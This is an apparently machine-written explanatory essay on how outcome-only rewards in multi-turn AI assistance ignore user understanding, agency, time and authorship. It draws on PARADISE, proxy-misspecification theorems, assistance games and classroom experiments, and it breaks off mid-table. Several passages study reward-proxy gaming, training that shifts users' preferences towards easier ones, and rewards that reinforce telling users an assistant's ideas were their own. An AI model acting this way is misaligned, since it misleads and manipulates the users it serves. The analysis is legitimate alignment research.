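# What outcome-only rewards in multi-turn assistance ignore about the user's experience

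## What a final-output reward scores and what it leaves out

In multi-turn assistance, a person and an AI assistant work together over several exchanges. The person asks for something, the assistant replies, and the person corrects it or adds detail until there is an essay, a program or a solved problem. The assistant is a language model, a program that generates text. Developers shape its behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, receives a numerical score (the reward) for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The finished product is convenient to score because code, for example, passes or fails its tests regardless of how the conversation went. A reward that depends only on the conversation's final product is called *outcome-only*.

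Suppose a researcher needs a grant application. In the first of two possible conversations, the assistant immediately writes a full draft. The researcher reads it and sends a one-line correction, does the same with a second long draft, then reads and submits the third. In the second conversation, the assistant starts by asking which of the lab's results the proposal should rest on and whether the aim is to explain an effect or make use of it. The researcher answers and chooses one of the possible arguments, and the assistant writes it up. A review panel would rate the two applications equally good, so an outcome-only reward gives both conversations the same score, even though only the second leaves the researcher able to defend the proposal.

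### How one number changes every reply

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that learns by trial and error. The *state* is the room's temperature, and the *action* is switching the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and training changes this rule. The thermostat can't control how fast the room warms up, because that depends on physics.

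In an assisted conversation the state is everything on the page so far, the action is the assistant's next reply, and the policy is the language model. The user takes the place of the physics, reading each reply and typing something back. The whole sequence, from the opening request to the finished application, is a *trajectory*. Training then follows a rule called the policy gradient, which in its simplest form is

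$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, $J$ is the average reward the model earns, and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make reply $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The user's messages contribute no such term because the parameters don't control them.

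The same $R(\tau)$ multiplies every term in the sum, so if a conversation took four replies and the application got a high mark, the update makes all four more likely, including a muddled one that the user had to work around.

In practice developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, so that better-than-usual trajectories push probabilities up and worse ones push them down. One baseline that Lambert describes is the average score of the *other* attempts at the same request. Say the model attempts the grant request three times: the drafting conversation scores 0.8, the questioning conversation scores 0.8, and a third attempt ends in a weak application that scores 0.5. Each of the two good conversations then gets $0.8 - (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.15$, and the weak one gets $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$. Every reply in the drafting conversation receives exactly as much encouragement as every reply in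 the questioning conversation. With only those two in the comparison, both would get zero and the model would learn nothing from them. (This is indifference. Nothing in the arithmetic so far pushes the model *towards* long drafts.)

### An outcome-only reward in practice

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training environment, built at Meta, that closely fits the definition. In its programming task, the assistant must write a Python function from a short description that omits many of the details. It can question a simulated user, a second language model that can see the correct code and replies in ordinary prose. After at most ten rounds, the assistant submits its function, ten hidden unit tests run, and the reward is 1 or 0. In a companion task, the assistant designs a web page, and the reward, again given only at the end, is the page's visual similarity to a reference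 page.

A reward for correct code also indirectly rewards questions that lead to correct code, because the assistant has to get missing details from the user. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, solved 16.2% of the programming tasks when it had to answer immediately and 40.4% when it could talk to the simulated user first. But the reward reflects only what affects the code, so an assistant that needs nine questions to get it right receives the same reward of 1 as an assistant that needs two.

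Zhou and colleagues also trained a second model, a critic, to score each turn separately, which raised a small model's success rate to 40.4%, from 34.4% with the best competing method. The critic learned to score turns by comparing trajectories with higher and lower final rewards, with access to the correct solution, so a turn scores well if it helps produce the right code. This solves *credit assignment* (working out which reply contributed to the result), but the scores don't measure what the exchange was like for the user.

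### Next-turn rewards and process supervision

Two other ideas sit close enough to outcome-only reward that people mix them up with it.

A *next-turn reward* scores one reply without regard to later turns. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative replies to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant trains against that model. As Lambert explains, each episode consists of one prompt and one reply, and the reply has no influence on which prompt comes next. Under such a reward, the long, polished first draft of the grant application probably beats a reply consisting of two questions, because the questions only help later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *COLLABLLM* that replies that each score well need not add up to a good conversation. An outcome-only reward on the full trajectory avoids this problem,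 since the questions get credit for the application they lead to. A next-turn reward can take some account of the user's experience, for instance if the raters dislike long replies, while still ignoring later turns.

*Process supervision* is the more confusing term, because "process" there means the model's own reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained models to grade solutions to mathematics problems. Under outcome supervision, the grader learned only from whether the final answer was right. Under process supervision, it learned from 800,000 human labels that marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. The grader trained on step labels was clearly better at picking out correct solutions, and found one for 78% of the test problems. The experiment did not involve a user.

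*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) observes that most reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks relies on outcome-level rewards alone, and objects that these rewards give no guidance about the model's internal reasoning. Process supervision addresses that objection, but an assistant trained with it could reason correctly at every step and still produce a grant application that the user can't explain.

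The alternative, called a *process-aware reward* here, scores at least one thing the user cares about in how the work happens or how it affects them, either alongside or instead of the final product. It can be given at any point. Even a single score at the end of the conversation is process-aware if it includes a penalty for the amount of text the user had to read. A user's satisfaction rating isn't strictly outcome-only either, since the user may be rating the conversation along with the result.

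### Four values that can vary behind the same product

*Understanding* is what the user knows about the work and its subject once the work is finished. The two applications may contain the same paragraph on why the study needs a particular control group. The researcher who chose the argument can reconstruct the reason, but the one who skimmed three drafts may not be able to. This difference isn't visible in the application, but it shows up in an *unaided test*, which the person takes after the assisted work and without the assistant. A grant interview is roughly this kind of test.

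*Agency* is the user's actual say over the decisions made during the task. In the drafting conversation, the assistant picked the argument and the researcher adjusted two lines of it. Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026) argue in *Alignment-Process-Outcome* that looking only at outcomes can hide whether a collaboration was merely nominal, with one party's intentions never entering the decisions. They picture a task as a disk, where distance from the centre is progress and the angle is which possible solution the work is heading for. They infer from the independence of these two directions that process and outcome can vary independently. But the independence comes from their choice of coordinates, so the disk illustrates the gap without being evidence for it. The grant example relies only on the more modest claim that an assistant can happen to choose what the user would have chosen, which yields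 the same product even though the user had less say in it.

*Time* is the easiest of the four to count. A conversation has an *interaction cost*, which is the reading, writing, waiting and correcting it requires of the user, and the finished text doesn't show it. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) reports two travel-planning sessions with the same quality rating whose interaction costs differed about seventyfold. Fewer words are not always better for the user, since a question that takes a minute to answer may be what produces understanding.

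*Authorship* is the user's part in producing the work, and the feeling of having it is called *psychological ownership*. A user can have more agency than authorship, or less. Someone who makes every decision but writes none of the sentences has a lot of agency and a weaker claim to authorship. The reverse is true of someone who writes every sentence but follows the assistant's plan.

Grant funders also have rules about authorship. The US National Institutes of Health announced in *Apply Responsibly* (2025) that, from the receipt date of 25 September 2025, it would not consider applications if AI had substantially developed them or any of their sections, because it does not regard these as the applicant's original ideas. The drafting conversation seems clearly covered by this rule. The questioning conversation is less clear, because the ideas are the researcher's but the assistant wrote the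 prose. Other funders have different rules. The Humboldt Foundation's *The use of generative AI* (2025) welcomes AI as an aid and doesn't require applicants to disclose it. It does, however, ask an applicant's academic host to describe how they came into contact with the applicant and the proposal, since this may indicate the applicant's personal contribution. So funders can treat two texts of equal quality differently because of how they were written, and a reward computed from the text can't reflect that difference.

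How much these omissions matter depends on the user. Someone who wants a script to rename four hundred files, and will never open it, may not care at all about understanding or authorship. They want not much beyond a working script and a little attention to their time.

### PARADISE: an early formula for success and cost

Concern about the time and effort a dialogue demands of its user predates language models. In the 1990s, engineers had trouble comparing the systems they were building to answer spoken enquiries. In one study of two train-timetable services, Agent A asked callers to confirm details with a yes or no, while Agent B included its guess in the next question and left the caller to object if it was wrong. Agent A completed more enquiries, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and the study provided no way to determine which difference mattered more.

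Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, a framework from AT&T Labs, proposed to settle such questions by asking users how satisfied they were and working backwards. Their formula is

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

The quantity $\kappa$ measures task success. The evaluator lists the facts that caller and system ought to exchange (Torino, Milano, evening, 8 p.m.) and counts how often they got them right. If $P(A)$ is the share they got right and $P(E)$ is the share that chance alone would produce, then

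$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

so complete success gives 1 and a result no better than luck gives 0. Each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances, the elapsed time, or the number of *repair* utterances that go on sorting out misunderstandings. The function $\mathcal{N}$ subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which puts seconds, utterances and $\kappa$ on a common scale. The weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ come from a linear regression that finds the combination of success and costs that best predicts the users' satisfaction ratings.

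In these terms an outcome-only reward is the special case where every $w_i$ is zero.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for sixteen callers. The regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. The total number of utterances dropped out, largely because it rose and fell with the number of repairs. Two of the callers closely resemble the two grant applicants. Both got the train they wanted, so $\kappa = 1$ for each. One needed 23 utterances, 10 of them repairs, and gave a satisfaction rating of 4. The other needed 10 utterances, with a single correction that counts as half a repair because it also moved the enquiry forward, and gave a 6. Task success alone scores the two dialogues equally, while the full formula gives about 0.83 for the long one and 1.43 for the short one. Agent B also scored higher on average, despite its lower success rate,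 though that difference was not statistically significant.

PARADISE was an evaluation method, but it was already close to a training signal. Once the weights are set, nobody needs to survey users again, and Walker and colleagues suggested that a system with two ways to repair a misunderstanding should choose the one with the higher predicted performance. They also warned against reusing weights from one task in another, and acknowledged that $\kappa$ doesn't distinguish a good solution from a merely correct one, for example an express train from a local one. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), later tests on working systems for email, voice dialling and train schedules showed that the framework could predict users' ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that evaluators now use it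 much less, mostly as a baseline for newer methods, because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

Of the four process values, only time enters the formula directly. Understanding, agency and authorship count only as far as they affect the user's satisfaction rating. That is probably fine for a train enquiry, because the user won't have to explain or defend the timetable. But a researcher who has just received a good grant application may be very satisfied with it, and discover only weeks later that they can't answer an interview panel's questions about the control group.

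## Theory: when an omitted value is damaged and when it is not

An outcome-only reward no longer scores the two grant conversations equally when explaining things to the researcher uses up something also needed for the product, such as conversation turns or the researcher's attention.

### Ten turns to divide

Suppose a conversation lasts ten turns, and the assistant spends each turn either producing the work or explaining it. Let $q$ be the number of producing turns and $u$ the number of explaining turns, so $q + u = 10$. The user values both, and the first turn of each kind is worth more to them than the next:

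$$U = \sqrt{q} + \sqrt{u}$$

An outcome-only reward rises with $q$ and ignores $u$, so training pushes the assistant towards $q = 10$ and $u = 0$, which gives the user a utility of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The best split for the user is five turns of each, which gives $2\sqrt{5} \approx 4.47$. But the product contributes only $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ of that, down from 3.16, so the user's best conversation scores well below the one that explains nothing.

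Most of the damage comes from the tenth producing turn. With nine producing turns and one explaining turn, utility is $3 + 1 = 4$. Converting the explaining turn into a tenth producing turn adds 0.16 to the value of the product and subtracts 1 from the value of understanding.

### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world $s$ is a list of $L$ attributes, and a person wants more of each. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which combinations are possible, and more of any attribute always uses up some of what the constraint allows. Each attribute $k$ also has a floor $b_k$. The AI system receives a *proxy*, a score that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes.

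Their first theorem is that if optimization settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If a missing attribute were above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so it would not have settled. In the ten-turn case, $L = 2$, $J = 1$, and the floor is zero turns spent explaining. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result may not even be bad for the person, who may care so little about the missing attribute that its floor is the best level for it.

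They illustrate the model with a system that recommends posts. Ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being count equally, and their squares can sum to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. If the designers score only revenue and engagement quality, the system ends up with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, the total rises at first and then falls.

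The same can happen over ten turns. An early, clumsy assistant might spend two turns producing, two explaining, and six on misunderstandings, for a utility of 2.83. If training first converts the six wasted turns into production, utility rises to 4.24. If it then converts the two explaining turns too, utility falls to 3.16. The product score improves throughout, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell when training starts to lower the user's utility.

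Their second theorem gives the conditions for much worse results, where utility ends up below any level one cares to name. One condition is that the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as $u$ is *compact* for every $u$. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the typical cause. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as

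$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$$

which is the utility gained per unit of the scarce resource spent on it. Compactness follows if every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and no attribute ever becomes almost free. The other condition is that at least one missing attribute has a low enough floor.

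The ten-turn case has diminishing returns, but the omitted value can't fall very far because the least the assistant can explain is nothing. The user ends up with 3.16 at worst. Of the four process values, the stronger theorem seems most likely to apply to time, since a conversation can always take longer, and under an outcome-only reward any number of extra rounds is worth a slightly better product.

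Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes help. If the system can hold the missing attributes constant, every gain on the proxy is a real gain. The clumsy assistant would then keep the two explaining turns and reach 4.24, close to the best possible 4.47. Holding an attribute constant is difficult in practice, though, because it requires a way to detect changes in that attribute. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy to contain the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. That guarantees improvement as long as the system moves slowly between updates and doesn't waste resources.

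### Paying for one task out of two

Thirty years earlier, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) had studied a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

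In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the school can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of measured result is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. $C_{12}$ is the amount by which effort on one raises the teacher's cost of extra effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on thinking rises as that effort increases. If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks are *substitutes*, and the bonus should be smaller than $B_1$, possibly even negative. If $C_{12}$ is negative, the tasks are *complements*, meaning that teaching basic skills makes teaching thinking easier, and the bonus should be larger than $B_1$.

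In Holmstrom and Milgrom's more extreme example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and a careless job is worth nothing. The best contract then pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, because the contractor will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks, while any bonus would draw all the effort to finishing on time.

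*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in the same economic tradition, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result directly to AI alignment. The analogy is imperfect because a teacher's tasks compete when teaching is tiring, while an assistant's tasks compete mainly for the user's attention and room in the conversation. The flat fee also has no equivalent, because a model that gets the same reward for everything learns nothing. The closest option is to train less intensively on the product score so that more of the model's earlier behaviour remains, but this protects explanation only if the model was already explaining.

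Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer could similarly train one assistant to write the draft and use a second, which gets no product score, to talk the user through it. The user would still need enough attention for both.

### When the product score is enough

In both models, the harm arises because unmeasured values compete with measured ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell create this competition by assuming that every attribute uses up the shared resource. That assumption fails if explaining something to the user also improves the product.

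Suppose that each of the first two explaining turns lets the user catch a mistake, and so improves the product as much as two producing turns would. An outcome-only reward now favours eight producing turns and two explaining turns, because the product is then worth $8 + 4 = 12$ turns of work, up from 10. It doesn't favour more explaining turns because they wouldn't improve the product. The user gets a utility of $\sqrt{12} + \sqrt{2} \approx 4.88$. They would still prefer seven explaining turns, which would give 5.29, but they now get 92% of the best possible utility, compared with 71% in the original example.

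Clarifying questions are the standard case. The programming task of Zhou and colleagues showed how much they can improve the code, but better code doesn't show that the questions used the user's time well. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines the user's reward as the value of the result minus the burden of reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong thing. Its method, REVOIR, keeps a set of guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only when the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

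The cost term can change whether it is better to ask a question or draft immediately. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, a correct draft is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and a question subtracts 0.1 from the value to the user. If the first draft is final, drafting immediately is worth 0.5 and asking first is worth 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong draft, which also subtracts 0.1, drafting immediately is worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95$, more than asking first. But if reading each draft also subtracts 0.2, asking first is worth 0.7 and drafting immediately only 0.65. An outcome-only reward sets the cost term to zero. Asking first still scores higher when the first draft is final, but both approaches score 1 when the user can correct it.

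Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user. They scored each answer for correctness and subtracted a penalty for each clarification. With the penalty at zero, which is the outcome-only case, REVOIR came second. When the first answer was final, it came first at any penalty above 0.008. On household cooking tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. No real users took part, so the penalties were the researchers' assumptions.

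Time can also affect an outcome-only reward if the user can leave. Suppose the user in the programming task has a 10% chance of giving up after each question, and that a completed task scores 1 and an abandoned one scores 0. An assistant that needs two questions then has an expected reward of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and one that needs nine has $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. Training with a simulated user who has limited patience relies on this effect.

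The protection depends on people leaving, and on the developer counting abandoned conversations as failures. An employee who has to use the company's assistant may sit through all nine questions. The protection also doesn't cover harms the user notices too late, because someone who doesn't realise they can't explain their control group has no reason to leave.

Testing the user afterwards and adding the result to the reward is a more direct way to account for understanding. If the test measures $u$ accurately and the reward is $\sqrt{q} + \sqrt{u}$, training leads to five turns of each, and nobody has to score the explanations. This reward is process-aware but is still a single, convenient number at the end. It requires a person who can learn and is willing to take the test.

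### Can a broader definition of "outcome" solve the problem?

If the final score can include a test of the user's knowledge, perhaps it can include everything else too. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, offers two terms for discussing this. A *culmination outcome* is the final result, while a *comprehensive outcome* also includes how the result came about and who chose it. Sen's example is a guest at a garden party who would gladly take the most comfortable chair if the host assigned it to them, but doesn't want to be the person who rushes to grab it. The guest ends up in the same chair either way, so only the comprehensive outcomes differ.

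The broader definition solves the problem mathematically. The policy gradient works with any function of the trajectory, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model a reward that includes all $L$ attributes is no longer a faulty proxy. But the process values still have to be measured, and some are harder to measure than others.

Knowledge is part of the researcher's state at the end of the interaction. Two researchers who understand their application equally well will do equally well in the interview, however they came to understand it. Authorship depends on how the application was produced. Two researchers could have identical documents and the same knowledge, even if one devised the argument and the other studied it after the assistant devised it. No test of their knowledge could tell them apart, so a developer would need the transcript, and even that omits whatever the researcher worked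 out on paper beforehand. Agency and time also depend on the history of the interaction, though a clock is enough to record time.

Economists call the benefit people get from the history itself *procedural utility*. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) defines it as the well-being people gain from the processes they live and act under, because those processes meet needs for autonomy, competence and connection to others. *Beyond outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2005) includes the utility of activities people value for their own sake, which for some researchers would cover writing. Frey and colleagues accept the objection that procedural utility is just another outcome, if "outcome" means anything a person values, but reply that economists' working models contain mostly money and other instrumental results. They compare the term with "transaction costs", which were always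 costs but were easier to study once they had a name.

Frey and colleagues draw their evidence from courts, jobs and politics. In one study of arbitration, litigants who thought the procedure was fair were much more likely to accept the award, and fairness mattered more than the award's size or favourability. Self-employed people in three countries reported higher job satisfaction than employees after adjustment for pay, hours and other conditions, though Frey and colleagues concede that this comparison can't hold outcomes perfectly constant. In a survey of more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland, life satisfaction was higher where citizens had stronger rights to vote on local issues. The effect was about three times larger for citizens than for foreigners, who live under the same policies but can't vote. The Swiss comparison is the most convincing because it comes closest to separating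 the procedure from its results. These findings make it plausible that people value having a say in how an assistant does their work, but they don't show how much.

Psychological ownership complicates the division between states and histories. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), a survey, found that the feeling came from what people did along the way, such as writing the prompts, iterating, and rejecting bad outputs. The feeling is a state that a questionnaire can measure at the end. But a reward based on the answers would also reinforce telling users that the assistant's ideas were their own, which makes them feel more ownership without changing authorship.

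### Assistance games: aiming at the person's whole reward

So far the developer has had to decide in advance which values to score. In an *assistance game*, the assistant instead starts out uncertain about what the person wants and has to work it out during the task. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a human and an assistant share one reward. The reward depends on parameters $\theta$ that only the human knows at the start, and the two players' joint score is

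$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots\right], \qquad R_t = R(s_t, x_t, y_t; \theta)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $x_t$ is what the human does, $y_t$ is what the assistant does, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since the human's actions are an input to $R$, the reward can in principle depend on who did what. Asking, watching and responding to corrections all raise the assistant's score because they reveal $\theta$.

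Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant this way to help people build houses in Minecraft without showing it the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when building alone. When a player broke one misplaced block, the assistant would often remove the others.

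Yet the shared reward in this experiment measured only the finished product. Each correct block earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, regardless of who placed it, so a player who had been looking forward to building the roof earned just as much if the assistant built it. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose that a second model judge at the end of the conversation whether the task is complete, which is also an outcome-only reward. An assistance game covers the person's whole reward only if the designer lets $\theta$ describe all of it. REVOIR, which is also based on an assistance game, adds the user's effort but has no term for understanding or authorship.

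A wider $\theta$ would also be much harder to infer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone can't determine both what someone wants and how well they pursue it, even with a preference for simple explanations. Suppose the researcher accepts a long draft after a quick skim. Perhaps they don't care about understanding it, or perhaps they care a great deal but are tired and will regret skimming it when they get to the interview. The transcript is the same in both cases, so the designer has to assume which choices are mistakes.

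Computation also limits how well an assistant can do. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and learn from experience. They gave efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists believe is false. This is a worst-case bound, so an assistant may do much better on ordinary tasks. The 63% guarantee assumes that the interaction doesn't change the person's preferences.

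In long-term use, a user's preferences might well change in response to the assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses the example of Alice, who originally wanted to eat healthily and now wants something else, to raise the question of which Alice an assistant should serve. It argues that common training methods can reward a system for shifting preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If a student starts out wanting to learn to write but, after a term of being given finished essays, wants only the essays, the assistant would look successful when judged by the later preference.

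*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether $\theta$ exists at all. If some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them, then there is no true utility function to infer, and uncertainty about which function is correct doesn't cover the possibility that none is. In the ten-turn example, there would be no basis for calling five and five better than ten and none. One could still criticise an assistant that wastes turns, since using them better would improve one value without reducing the other.

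### Users who want only the product

A simpler objection is that many people don't want to understand or author the work, and that rewarding an assistant for these things would make it worse for them. The ten-turn example can include this. Give understanding a weight $w$, so that

$$U = \sqrt{q} + w\sqrt{u}$$

The best number of explaining turns is then $10w^2/(1 + w^2)$. For a user with $w = 1$, who values explanation as much as the product, an assistant that never explains loses 29% of the best possible utility. The loss is 11% for $w = 0.5$, where the best number is two turns, 2% for $w = 0.2$, and zero for $w = 0$. But if the developer builds in five explaining turns for everyone, the user with $w = 0$ gets a utility of 2.24 instead of 3.16. This is also a 29% loss, the same as when the assistant never explains to the user with $w = 1$.

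There is some evidence that handing over control can also be good for the user's experience. In *Human Tool*, a 2026 study, an AI agent ran the workflow and called on people only for things like preferences and creative judgement. The study reports better outputs, lower effort and greater immersion than in the comparison group. This counts against treating every reduction in what the user does as a harm, although the benefits it measured don't include what participants could later do alone.

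The weight $w$ also varies within one person. Participants in *Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026) were more or less open to the AI taking the initiative depending on the phase of the task and how confident they felt. One welcomed suggestions while brainstorming but not after settling on a direction. Another ignored them when sure of what to do and wanted them when lost, yet worried that an overly proactive AI would leave users with an "empty head". *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, concludes that how much agency people exercise often depends on their own choice as well as the task. Users reworked the assistant's output more as the stakes rose, except in the highest-stakes category, where they reworked it less and put more effort into understanding it.

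Any reward with fixed weights will therefore be wrong for many users. Dropping the product score would not solve the problem, because, as Li and colleagues warn, a collaboration can do well on process measures and still miss its goal. They call for measuring the result, the efficiency and the path together. Those measures would still need weights, and a user's current request may be a poor guide to them. A researcher may put $w$ near zero in the week of a Friday deadline and much higher in the week of the interview.

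## Experiments on what people can do after the assistant is gone

To find out whether the researcher understands the grant application, someone has to take the assistant away and ask questions. Most experiments on this follow the same plan. The experimenters randomly assign people to practise a task either with an AI assistant or without one, then give both groups the same test with no assistant available. This yields two comparisons:

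$$\Delta_{\text{practice}} = \bar{P}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{P}_{\text{control}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{test}} = \bar{T}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{T}_{\text{control}}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is a group's average score during practice and $\bar{T}$ is its average score on the unaided test. The first difference is close to what an outcome-only reward would measure, because it reflects the work people produce while they have help. The second estimates the effect on their understanding. If the first is positive and the second negative, the assistant has improved people's work during practice but reduced how much they learned.

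These experiments need a control group of people who practised alone. Anyone who has been getting answers from an assistant will probably score lower once it's gone, so that drop doesn't show how much they learned. The useful comparison is between their scores and the control group's. Even if they score lower than the control group, they haven't necessarily lost a skill, since they may only have missed the practice that the control group got.

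The design also fails if people use AI when they aren't supposed to. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's (2026) experiment on programmers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second pilot, about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In some other studies, participants were allowed to use ChatGPT during the final test, according to a review's warning cited in Oregon State University's *AI in education*. Such a test measures how well people perform with AI, as the practice scores already do.

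### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand students had one of two AI tutors, or neither, for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on closely matching problems. The practice and exam scores both counted towards their grades.

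The control classes practised with their textbooks and notes. A second set of classes had GPT Base, an open chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but with much longer instructions. These included the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes that teachers expected students to make, and directions to offer hints without giving away the answer.

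The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guided tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with the open chatbot did 17% worse than the control group, who had practised with a textbook. In the study's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the control group's average exam score is 0.32 out of 1 and the open-chatbot group's is 0.054 lower, so the 17% amounts to about five marks in a hundred. The guided-tutor group scored 0.004 below the control group, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The guided tutor therefore avoided the harm, but its large practice gains did not lead to better exam results.

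The open chatbot's effect seems to come from students copying its answers without thinking about them. It may also have taught them incorrect methods, since GPT-4 answered these problems correctly only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues could test this second explanation because each exam problem had a matching practice problem. If students had learned a faulty method, the chatbot's logical errors on a practice problem should have lowered their scores on the matching exam problem. Those errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. Two other findings suggest copying. Arithmetic errors, which high-school students should be able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, and the message students sent most often was "What is the answer?"

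The students who had used the open chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less, and those who had used the guided tutor thought they had done better when they hadn't. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford research review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), includes a trial by Kreijkes and colleagues that found something similar among 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15. Pupils who took notes on a text understood and remembered it better than pupils who only discussed it with a chatbot, yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. A reward based on users' satisfaction would therefore have favoured the worse method of study.

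In the Turkish school, by contrast, a reward based on practice scores would have favoured the guided tutor, which did less harm than the open chatbot. Students averaged about 0.65 in practice with the tutor and about 0.42 with the chatbot. But the tutor's students may have scored higher only because the chatbot was wrong half the time. If a chatbot always had the right answer, students could get nearly full marks in practice by copying it, and the practice score would no longer favour a tutor that gives hints.

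### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 adults in the United States for three online experiments of about 15 minutes each. Participants in the AI group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar. The experimenters had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution just by typing "answer?" After a series of problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

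Participants could also skip any problem. Since wrong answers carried no penalty and didn't affect their pay, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence separate from ability. The averages for the three unaided problems were:

| Experiment | Task | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
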